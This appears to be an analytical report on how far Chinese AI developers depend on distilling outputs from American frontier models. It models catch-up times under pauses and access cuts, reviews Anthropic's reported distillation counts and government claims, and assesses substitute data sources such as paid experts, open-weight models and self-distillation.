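| 0 | 100 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 66 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 39 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
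| 9 | 18 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. The gap starts at 100 points, so at first diffusion closes 10.6 points a month and the follower's own research closes another 2.4. After one month about 87 points remain, so diffusion closes only 9.3 points a month. The contribution from the follower's own research more than doubles over the year, but diffusion's contribution falls faster than that grows, so the follower's progress slows until it catches up.

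A six-month lag takes 12 months to close because the follower slows down as it catches up. The leader covered the same 100 points in six months, speeding up from 13 points a month to 21. The follower also starts at 13 points a month but ends at 5.5. While the leader was moving, the gap stayed open and diffusion stayed strong, so the follower could keep a steady six-month lag with little research of its own. Once the leader stops, the gap narrows and diffusion weakens, so the follower has to cover the last part of the distance mostly through its own research.

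A simpler version, in which the follower's own research never speeds up, gives a formula. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Then

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If diffusion is negligible, the ratio is close to 1 and the follower needs about as long as its lag. If diffusion provides 80% of progress, u is about 3.9 and the ratio is 2. The lag itself doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a follower with this degree of dependence needs twice its lag whatever the lag is. The 2026 measurements of between three and ten months would mean catch-up times of six to 20 months.

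A follower that depends heavily on the leader therefore takes longer to catch up once the leader stops. Gan repeated the full calculation for followers that also lag by six months but do more of their own research. A follower that gets 61% of its progress from diffusion catches up in 9.1 months, one that gets 41% catches up in 7.6 months, and one that keeps pace without any diffusion catches up in six months.

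#### When both sides pause

Gan also asks what happens if the follower agrees to stop too. Neither side's models improve, so the gap stays the same, but both sides keep adding chips. If the follower later breaks the agreement in secret, it starts from the old gap with much more compute:

| Months both have paused | Time the follower then needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
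| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

After 24 months, compute has doubled four times, a 16-fold increase, so the follower's own research starts out four times as fast. That cuts the catch-up time by more than half. But the follower catches up later overall, nearly 30 months after the pause began, compared with 12 months without the pause. The main consequence for governments is that a lead of constant size gives them less and less time to react.

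### Drawing level and overtaking

Some opponents of a slowdown expect Chinese companies to overtake American ones, according to WKAR, which is a stronger claim than that they would catch up. Most of what helps a follower catch up would not help it go further, because it would have nobody ahead to copy. In Gan's model, the follower loses all its diffusion at that point, and its own research runs only 13% as fast as that of a leader at the same level working at full speed.

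If the leader stays halted, the follower still passes it, but slowly. Gan considers a leader that waits 36 months while the follower never stops. The follower draws level after 12 months and, by his equations, is about a fifth of the way from level 0 to level 1 by month 36. The leader then restarts with all the compute it has accumulated, retakes the front in about two months and reaches level 1 first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead could still be valuable, for example if it found a military use for it, but Gan does not model what the follower might do with the lead.

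The leader restarts so quickly partly because Gan leaves its compute advantage intact. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, also treats compute as the main American advantage. He estimates the ratio at about nine to one between the two countries and 3.5 to one between a leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart. He thinks the 3.5-to-one advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which matches Gan's square-root rule. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' best models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many copies.

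Real followers could do better than Gan's, whose own research is worth only 1.7% of the leader's compute. That figure follows from his choice of targets, and he does not claim to have measured it. A follower that needed a full year to close a six-month gap would have to be weak on its own.

### How far to trust the 12 months

The 12-month figure is an input to Gan's model, because he chose the follower's parameters to produce it. He took the lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and both are forecasters' judgements. The group mentions distillation and American algorithms as reasons why China would take longer than its lag to catch up, but shows no calculation for the 12 months. Gan adds a consistent explanation of why a follower might need longer than its lag, and of what would have to be true for the two figures to be compatible.

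The 81% is uncertain for the same reason. Gan labels it "model implied, not directly measured". In his simpler version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. Within the AI Futures Project's own range for the lag, the follower could therefore be anywhere from almost completely dependent on diffusion to doing nearly half of its own research.

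Diffusion in proportion to the gap is also an assumption. It makes sense if followers copy the easy things first and the rest are harder to learn. But a follower could keep querying a frozen model for as long as the leader sold access to it, and each month of answers would add to the last. If a fixed stock of knowledge kept flowing at a steady rate, the follower would slow down less and catch up in less than 12 months. Hidden reasoning and closed accounts would slow the follower down. When Gan halves δ, the follower needs 14.9 months.

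Slower growth in compute makes less difference. The follower needs 13.3 months to catch up if its research capacity grows at half the rate, and 13.5 if its own research is a quarter slower throughout. Most of its progress in the first half-year comes from diffusion, which does not depend on chips in Gan's model. In practice, a follower needs some compute to train on a leader's answers and repeat its methods, so the model probably understates the effect of chip restrictions during a stall.

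#### Leaders that keep working in private

The argument holds only if the leaders really stop. Gan calculates that if a leader used 0.86% of its compute to make models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed, a follower would come very close but never overtake it. If the leader used 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. A leader that had publicly stopped could easily use 1% of its compute for research without outsiders noticing.

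Leaders already hold finished models back for months, so a halt in releases is weak evidence that research has stopped. ChinaTalk considers a rule that would make American developers hold each model for an extra six months of safety tests. Chinese developers would also get new models to learn from six months later, so the balance between the two countries' developers might barely change. The gap in public rankings would probably narrow for a while, since followers would still be learning from the last models released, but the leaders' best models would be at least as far ahead as before.

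Even a mandatory pause might leave some room for progress. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposed version covers internal models and could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. The group admits that companies might prepare training data for use after the pause, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

#### Stalls with a technical cause

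Gan's leader chooses to stop, and nothing prevents the follower from going further. If the leader instead stopped at a technical limit, the follower's own research would also stop producing gains there, but the follower could still copy everything that had worked below the limit.

Gan's equation gives an idea of how followers would catch up in the slowest case. If the follower's own research adds nothing and only diffusion is left, the gap halves every six and a half months. After a year 28% of it remains and after two years 8%, and it never closes completely. On the Artificial Analysis index, where the best open-weight model was 18 points behind in November 2026, this rate would leave a gap of 5 points after one year and 1.4 after two. The second gap would be hard to distinguish from a tie on a benchmark. So followers would appear to have caught up even in this case, and only a new method,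 found by them or by somebody else, would let anyone move ahead.

#### Replies from supporters of a slowdown

Many supporters of a slowdown accept that followers would gain ground, but dispute how much and how soon. Some say they are not asking for a one-sided halt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who want a pause want it to bind China too, and estimates that the concrete safety rules under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%.

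Others use the followers' dependence to argue for slowing down. If Chinese models improve because American ones do, slowing the American ones slows both. mtslive's *America First* makes this case and concludes that the US might be able to set the pace for the world without a treaty. The author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each new non-American model comes from the public abilities of American ones. The AI Futures Project agrees that a US pause would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

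The dependence argument is right that followers would slow down, but it does not show that the lead would last. In Gan's model, the follower slows from 13 points a month to 5.5 when the leader halts, but still catches up after a year. The lead lasts only if the leader keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. ChinaTalk looks at slowdowns in which leaders lose part of their compute or their use of AI for research, and finds that these would erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so a developer that gives up much of its compute loses less ground than one might expect.

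Parrack thinks the US could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or extend its lead by using, say, twice as much compute as China on AI research, and use the rest for safety and security. He also thinks racing ahead protects the lead less than it seems to, as long as a rival can steal a model's weights and close much of the gap overnight. A slowdown that gave American developers time to improve their security could leave them further ahead afterwards. This depends on their using the time that way, and it only applies if they slow down rather than stop. A leader that stops completely keeps its lead in compute, but the follower gets closer to its best model every month.

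## The case that followers fall behind without fresh teacher outputs

If the leaders keep improving but stop followers from training on their new models, followers would have to catch up with improving models using outputs from older ones. Some people expect followers would then fall behind, because they think much of followers' recent progress came from the leaders' models. Anthropic, OpenAI, US security officials and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that studies technological competition with China, have all supported parts of this argument.

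### Why a teacher goes out of date

A new frontier model can do tasks that its predecessor could not, and its answers show how to do them. Suppose a follower's model and an old teacher each solve 30 of 100 hard programming tasks, and a new teacher solves 70. The new teacher can supply worked solutions to at least 40 tasks that the follower's model fails. The follower can train on them directly, or use them as cold-start data so that RL can begin.

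As the student model absorbs these skills, it learns less from each further teacher output, so the follower needs a newer teacher. While the follower has access to frontier models, it gets one every few months. If access is cut, it has to develop each new skill itself while the leader moves on to the next.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the case most directly. The company thinks distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently, and that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It argues that people who don't know this wrongly conclude that US controls on chip exports have failed. It also argues that the controls limit distillation, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips.

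OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. Just Security, an American law and policy site, quotes this disclosure and treats distillation as part of the wider US-China contest for AI leadership.

US officials have made weak and strong versions of the claim. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that he also acknowledged the copies lack the full abilities of the originals.

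In September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went much further, writing in a joint advisory that distillation campaigns are "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI, according to CyberScoop. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

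An access cut would hurt followers far more if the agencies are right than if only Kratsios is. A follower that uses distillation to save money would have to spend more or accept a somewhat slower pace, while one whose whole strategy rests on distillation would lose most of its speed.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* stresses that a student model keeps what it has learned, and that anyone can reuse it if the developer publishes the weights. On this view, cutting access would stop future gains from distillation but not undo past ones, so followers would fall behind only because the leaders kept improving.

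### What Anthropic has counted

Most public figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which has published them three times. It counts exchanges, presumably meaning one request and the model's reply. Its first disclosure was in February. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports its June accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. The September figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

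| Disclosed | Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
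| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The September figures total about 190 million. Adding the June figure would probably count some exchanges twice, because both Alibaba figures cover May and early June.

The number of exchanges rose steeply during the year. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day in July, and at that rate it would have matched its February total in just over four hours. Some of the increase may be due to better detection, since Anthropic had been building tools to spot this kind of traffic.

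The strongest evidence that followers need fresh teacher outputs is how MiniMax responded to a new Claude model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax would have had little reason to hurry if the older model had been just as useful. But more than half the traffic did not move, at least at first, so MiniMax may still have found the older model useful for some purposes.

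Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts. SCSP labels them allegations reported by the provider and notes that they are lower bounds covering different periods. Its headline total of 44.8 million, from the February and June disclosures, is slightly below the 45.35 million sum of its figures for individual companies. The totals differ because Anthropic gave its February total as "over 16 million", while the minimums for the three companies add up to 16.55 million.

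In testimony to the US Senate in April, Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, described the February figure as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". She said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered such use a breach of their terms of service. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for the export controls that its account supports, so it has an interest in how people interpret the numbers.

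### The denials

China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims of industrial-scale distillation baseless in fact and in law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In April the Chinese embassy had called the White House's version of the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. A centre at Fudan University argues that the dispute shows American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

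None of the accused companies seems to have publicly responded to the figures attributed to it. SCSP reports that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that many Western commentators were unsympathetic to Anthropic for a different reason. They pointed to its own record with other people's data, including a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This complaint is about fairness and is not evidence of how heavily the followers depend on Claude.

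### What the Chinese documents show

Reuters' evidence does not depend on a leader's own records. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times published the results in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

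Three of the papers describe what researchers took from the teacher:

- In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
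- In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

The Shanghai team in the first example warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made by others. Anthropic makes a similar argument, and the Shanghai team had used the method itself and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its importance.

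However, the February 2026 paper is evidence against the idea that only new teachers are useful. The researchers were still using GPT-4o as a teacher well over a year after OpenAI released it in May 2024. An old teacher can remain good enough for training a small model in a narrow skill. A developer trying to match the frontier has a different aim and needs a teacher better than its own best model.

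Many of the documents concern smaller and cheaper models for industry. Chinese government documents, including a January 2026 policy package on AI in manufacturing, encourage distillation for this purpose but do not tell companies to distil American models. The review therefore shows that the practice is widespread but gives little evidence of how much it contributed to the followers' flagship models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice was attractive because a team could use one expensive query repeatedly, by keeping a good answer and building further training around it.

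Reuters reported that a US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Use and gain

The number of queries shows how much a follower used a teacher model, but not how much its own model improved. In some of the exchanges Anthropic describes, Claude graded answers or wrote tasks for RL, which may help the follower's model without giving it any examples to imitate. Other replies may be duplicates or failures that the developer throws away.

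Even the amount of training text is unclear. If we assume, only to get a sense of scale, that the average reply was 1,000 tokens long, the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure would amount to 16 billion tokens, a little less than the 20-billion-token fine-tuning set of the open model Olmo 3. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 0.15 billion tokens, at most a small part of such a set. At the same length, the September figures would come to 190 billion tokens.

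Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes large gains plausible, but Anthropic published no numbers with the claim. The gain would also depend on the student model, since one that is already strong has less to learn from the same answers. Independent distillation experiments are a better guide to the size of the gain than query counts.

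Benchmarks do not settle the matter either. SCSP is worried about distillation, but it accepts that Chinese developers have made real engineering progress and that benchmark scores alone cannot separate this progress from gains due to distillation. Using an Epoch AI chart, it estimates that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later SCSP comparison lists Kimi K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163, a gap of 5.

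These changes do not closely follow Anthropic's counts of exchanges. The gap narrowed most before January 2025, but the largest campaigns date from the middle of 2026. Alibaba's count for May to July was more than six times Moonshot's, yet the model SCSP compared with Anthropic's best public model was Moonshot's Kimi K3. Neither observation refutes the case for dependence, because followers may have learned from OpenAI's models in 2024, Moonshot may have used other teachers, and the companies differ in compute and skill. But both observations make it hard to infer the size of the gain from the number of exchanges.

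A direct test would train two versions of a follower's model with the same compute, one with the teacher's outputs and one without. Followers could run this test privately, but they have little incentive to publish a result showing that they depend on a rival.

### Gan's model without diffusion

The effects of heavy dependence are easier to calculate than its existence is to establish. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, diffusion initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. Removing diffusion means setting δ, the share of the gap that it closes each month, to zero.

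#### The first month

The leader starts at level 0 and moves at 0.01235 a month. The follower starts at −0.0585. Research at level 1 is ten times as fast as at level 0 for the same compute, so at level F it is 10^F times as fast. The follower's own research would advance it by 0.001616 a month at level 0. At its actual level the speed is

0.001616 × 10^(−0.0585) = 0.00141.

Diffusion adds δ times the gap, or

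0.1063 × 0.0585 = 0.00622.

The gap therefore grows at first by 0.01235 − 0.00141 − 0.00622 = 0.0047 a month. If δ is zero, the last term disappears and the gap grows by 0.01235 − 0.00141 = 0.0109 a month, more than twice as fast.

The gap widens even with diffusion because the leader is speeding up, although the follower stays about six months behind.

#### A halted leader

Now suppose that the leader also stops on the day of the cut. The follower has to climb from −0.0585 to 0 using only its own research, which doubles in capacity every 12 months. Its speed in month t at level F is

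0.001616 × 2^(t/12) × 10^F.

Dividing by 10^F and adding up over the whole climb, which takes T months, gives

(10^0.0585 − 1) ÷ ln 10 = 0.001616 × (12 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/12) − 1).

The left side is 0.0626 and the right side is 0.0280 × (2^(T/12) − 1), so 2^(T/12) = 3.24 and T = 12 × log₂ 3.24. The follower therefore needs 20.3 months without diffusion, compared with 12 months with it. A formula in Gan's appendix gives the same result when the follower's research capacity is 13.1% of the leader's.

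In Gan's own example, a follower without diffusion catches up in six months, but he assumes that its research is much stronger so that it can keep pace from the start. Here the follower loses diffusion without any stronger research to compensate.

#### A leader that keeps going

Gan's equation can also model a leader that continues at full speed. An access cut might leave the follower with the leader's last accessible model. The third column of the table covers this case by applying diffusion only to the gap between the follower and the leader's level on the day of the cut. The starting gap is again 100 points.

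| Month | Diffusion continues | Diffusion from the old model only | No diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 points, 6 months behind | 100 points, 6 months behind | 100 points, 6 months behind |
| 6 | 168 points, 5.9 months | 208 points, 8 months | 252 points, 10.7 months |
| 12 | 322 points, 5.7 months | 503 points, 12 months | 560 points, 15.1 months |

Learning from the old model helps the follower at first. After six months, the follower that still learns from it is 8 months behind the leader, compared with 10.7 months for a follower with no diffusion. But in month 12 the follower catches up with the old model and can learn nothing more from it. By then its lag has doubled to a year, and it has only its own research to rely on. The follower with no diffusion does worse, and still hasn't reached the leader's starting level when the leader reaches level 1 in month 18.

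Diffusion holds the lag steady because it strengthens as the gap widens. If the leader moves at a constant speed ν and the follower's own research at a constant speed a, the gap settles at

(ν − a) ÷ δ.

If the leader gains 13 points a month, the follower's own research adds 2.4 and δ is 0.106, the gap settles at 100 points. Halving δ doubles that gap to 200. As δ approaches zero, the settled gap grows without limit, and at zero a follower whose own research is slower than the leader's falls further behind every month.

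#### What the cut would really remove

These results overstate the effect of withholding outputs because δ covers all diffusion, including through published methods and staff changing jobs, and blocking access to models' outputs would stop neither.

Nobody has measured what share of diffusion comes from teacher outputs. If it were half, losing them would reduce δ to about 0.053. The gap would then widen at first by 0.0078 a month instead of 0.0047, and the follower would need 14.9 months to catch a halted leader, about three months more than with full access. If it were a tenth, losing them would make little difference.

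## The case that losing the teacher is a temporary setback

Some people close to the industry think followers would recover fairly soon after losing access to frontier models. They accept that followers train on answers from the leaders' models, but think followers could get similar data elsewhere and already do the most important part of training themselves. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argued this in June 2026 against people who expected Chinese progress to stop or slow sharply without American models. Zyphra also trains on the output of other developers' models, so Millidge knows the technique well but is not a neutral observer.

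### Millidge's argument

His argument has five premises:

1. Followers mostly use a teacher's answers as cold-start data, in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning.
2. The large gains come afterwards, from RL on the model's own attempts, where another model's attempts would do harm.
3. RL needs some initial success, but a developer can produce it without a teacher. The model tries each task many times, the developer fine-tunes it on the successful attempts, and the cycle repeats. This wastes some compute.
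4. Weak starting skill is rarely what holds RL back. The harder problems are building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on, making checkers reliable, and keeping a large training run stable. Followers have to solve these with their own engineering anyway.
5. People can replace models as teachers. American developers already pay experts in mathematics, medicine and finance to write out their reasoning, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and China has plenty of experts too.

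Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that teacher data mainly gets reasoning started. He thinks distillation mattered more before developers scaled up RL, because fine-tuning then accounted for a larger share of a model's gains. DeepSeek showed early on that RL could produce reasoning without cold-start data, though less efficiently.

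Whether the third premise holds depends on how hard the task is. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. If fine-tuning on the successes raises its rate to one in 20, the next round needs a fifth as many attempts per success. But if it succeeds once in a million attempts, the developer needs about a million attempts for each example, while a teacher that solves the task half the time needs about two. A teacher saves few attempts on tasks slightly beyond the follower's ability and many on tasks far beyond it.

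Those far-off tasks are often the ones where the leaders have just made progress. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field, citing CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks, because a teacher can supply answers, write RL tasks and help grade attempts at them. But Lambert doubts that followers use the strongest models as live graders, since their grades are messy and the models are too expensive.

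### Xu's version

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese developers before publishing his view in June 2026. He thinks they distil mainly to make up for a shortage of good data. Independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are the most desperate, because developers inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business, such as ByteDance's videos or Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. Xu therefore expects losing access to frontier models to be a "temporary setback" that hurts the independent developers most.

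In February, Anthropic accused only independent companies, which fits this division. Its later accusations fit less well, because Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had by far the highest count, and the September list also included Xiaomi. Large companies may need a teacher less than small ones do, but Alibaba, at least, seems to have wanted one very much.

### Substitutes for a closed frontier teacher

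#### Paid experts

Human experts can teach skills that no model has yet, and leaders get some of their own training data this way. The main drawbacks are cost and speed. According to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert platforms pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan for a task that can take hours. Lambert puts fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts. At these rates, a million human-written examples would cost 100 to 500 million yuan, or very roughly $15 million to $70 million. If each example took three hours, writing them all would take 1,500 people a year of full-time work.

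A large developer could afford that, but the quality is uncertain. Xu found no full-fledged data industry in China, and one team told him it had wasted its time trying local vendors. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration called for experts to do more of this work, including for RL. Xu thinks an industry will grow once developers want one, because the business needs little capital or advanced technology.

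Chinese developers can meanwhile buy training data and RL environments from American vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year on these vendors' data services of all kinds. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine American companies selling to Chinese developers. Some sell RL environments, such as a copy of PowerPoint in which a model practises making slides, with a list of criteria for marking them. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win more clients, including Chinese developers. But buying from these vendors replaces one American supplier with another, and Washington could restrict these sales too.

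#### Open-weight models

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a follower has already downloaded. Thinking Machines, an American company, released a model called Inkling in July 2026. It pre-trained Inkling from scratch, then fine-tuned it on data from several open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the compute. Most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts by Inkling itself.

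In the company's comparison, which mixes its own results with outside ones, Inkling beat K2.5, one of its teachers, on 15 of 18 capability tests, although K2.5 was about half a year old by then. Inkling trailed Z.AI's newer GLM-5.2 on 12 of the 14 tests for which both had scores, and was further behind the best closed models.

Running an open-weight teacher requires chips. Interconnects reports that the Olmo 3 project used millions of GPU hours (time on AI chips) to generate its synthetic data. A follower that queries a closed model pays to use the provider's chips instead, which is one reason distillation appeals to developers short of compute. Switching to open-weight teachers would shift more of that work to chips the follower owns or can rent.

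Open-weight teachers are not necessarily worse. Lambert reports that the leading open projects on reasoning data have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

#### Other closed models

If only one or two leaders block followers, the followers can still learn from the other leaders' models, and Moonshot has reportedly already switched teachers. According to Interconnects, many models are now good enough to teach mathematics. In February, its assessment was that Claude Opus 4.6 was unmatched as an agent, but it expected that advantage to fade within months. A blocked follower might then lose a few months on each new skill while it waits for a second leader to match the first. If all the leaders closed access, followers could no longer switch.

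#### Data already collected

A follower that loses its teacher keeps the answers it has already collected, and some large sets are public. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, contains 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. Anyone can download enough reasoning data for a typical fine-tuning set at almost no cost. This data will probably remain useful for starting RL on older kinds of task, but it can't contain worked examples of skills that models acquired later.

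#### The developer's own models

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 shows how a developer can use its own models as teachers. According to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, Microsoft used RL to turn copies of one base model into three specialists (science and mathematics, coding and tool use, and helpfulness and safety), then distilled them into one model. Suleyman (2026) states in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that Microsoft did this without distilling from other companies' models. In Microsoft's tests the model did best in mathematics and trailed rivals in graduate-level science and agentic coding.

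An earlier version of a model can also protect skills that new training might damage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training the final version of a small model with two teachers. A specialist in following instructions, made with RL, corrected the model's attempts at that skill, and a frozen earlier version of the model corrected everything else.

A developer that already has a good teacher model can save a lot of compute by distilling from it. Alibaba's Qwen3 report, as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), found that on-policy distillation brought a model to 74.4% on a 2024 mathematics competition in 1,800 GPU hours, while RL took 17,920. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving from on-policy self-distillation at 10 to 100 times for similar reasoning ability, because the model gets feedback on every token instead of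 one score for a whole attempt. These savings apply only to passing on skills that a model already has, so the developer still needs the full amount of compute to train the first model that has them.

### ByteDance's experience

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the closest thing to a test of developing models without outside teachers. In 2023 it barred text generated by OpenAI's GPT models from its training data, according to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, which summarises a Chinese report based on anonymous sources. The company later compared its models' answers with GPT's, partly to catch annotators who had secretly used GPT. Data that a developer pays people to produce may therefore still come partly from a rival's model.

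Researchers in Seed, ByteDance's AI team, asked for an exception to the ban on distillation at least three times: after DeepSeek released R1, when American developers began using Nvidia's Blackwell chips at scale, and after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The last time, some proposed distilling only open-weight models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, refused that too, but the team may distil from ByteDance's own models. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance’s Seed team won’t rely on AI distillation* (2026) describes a narrower policy, stated to the Seed team, rather than a company-wide ban on all distillation.

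According to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*, Zhang accepts that ByteDance may be behind for a while and thinks distillation gets in the way of real long-term breakthroughs. Stan (2026) points out in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that several smaller Chinese rivals that Anthropic has accused of distillation have overtaken ByteDance's models. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal relayed a report by The Information that some ByteDance employees see the refusal to distil as one reason the company's language models trail those of other Chinese developers.

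This is some evidence that doing without teachers holds back even a rich company. ByteDance has more money and staff than Moonshot, and its video model Seedance 2.0 competes with the best in the world, so a general lack of skill probably doesn't explain its lag in language models. But those models rarely appear on international rankings, which makes them hard to compare, and companies differ in many other ways. Nobody has published measurements over time showing whether ByteDance's lag has grown or stayed the same since 2023.

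### When followers teach one another

If every leader closed access, followers could still improve by learning from one another's models. For example, if one follower's model scores 60 in mathematics and 40 in coding, and another's scores 40 and 60, each can learn from the other until both score 60 on both tests. After that, neither can learn more from the other, and further progress has to come from a developer's own research or RL.

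Students can surpass their teachers if they add such work. Inkling did so with K2.5, and Interconnects notes that a version of Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, the larger model in the same family, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Xu's claim that a distilled model can never surpass its teacher is therefore too strong. Followers could also advance as a group if one found an improvement and the others copied it, and open weights would speed this up.

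Other evidence suggests that the group would mostly become more alike. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. Microsoft argues that students inherit their teachers' design choices and generalise less easily, though it was promoting a model made without outside teachers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a count in which the share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The count includes people who adapt models as well as developers of new ones, but it shows how quickly a field can settle on one family.

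The group would also need new ideas. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. It expects developers with little compute to find new methods more slowly, if anything, than those with a lot. Similar models are not necessarily worse, but if every follower copies the same few recipes, fewer of them are looking for new ones.

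No existing case shows what followers would do without new frontier models to learn from. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, so Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly, through Moonshot's models. Sequoia describes this route from American closed models through Chinese open weights to American developers. Chinese authorities could also cut it off, since they have reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to their most advanced models.

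### A one-time delay or a slower pace

Even if every substitute for the teacher works, the lag can grow. Sequoia argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and a near-frontier one, and that developers without a teacher must work out the new skills themselves or wait for someone else to release them. Either takes time, during which the leaders keep improving. Followers that adapt may therefore regain their old pace but remain further behind than before.

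In Gan's model, a follower has to add 2.4 points a month through its own research to stay 100 points behind a leader gaining 13 a month. If a cut halved diffusion, the follower's own research would have to add 7.7 points a month to make up for the loss.

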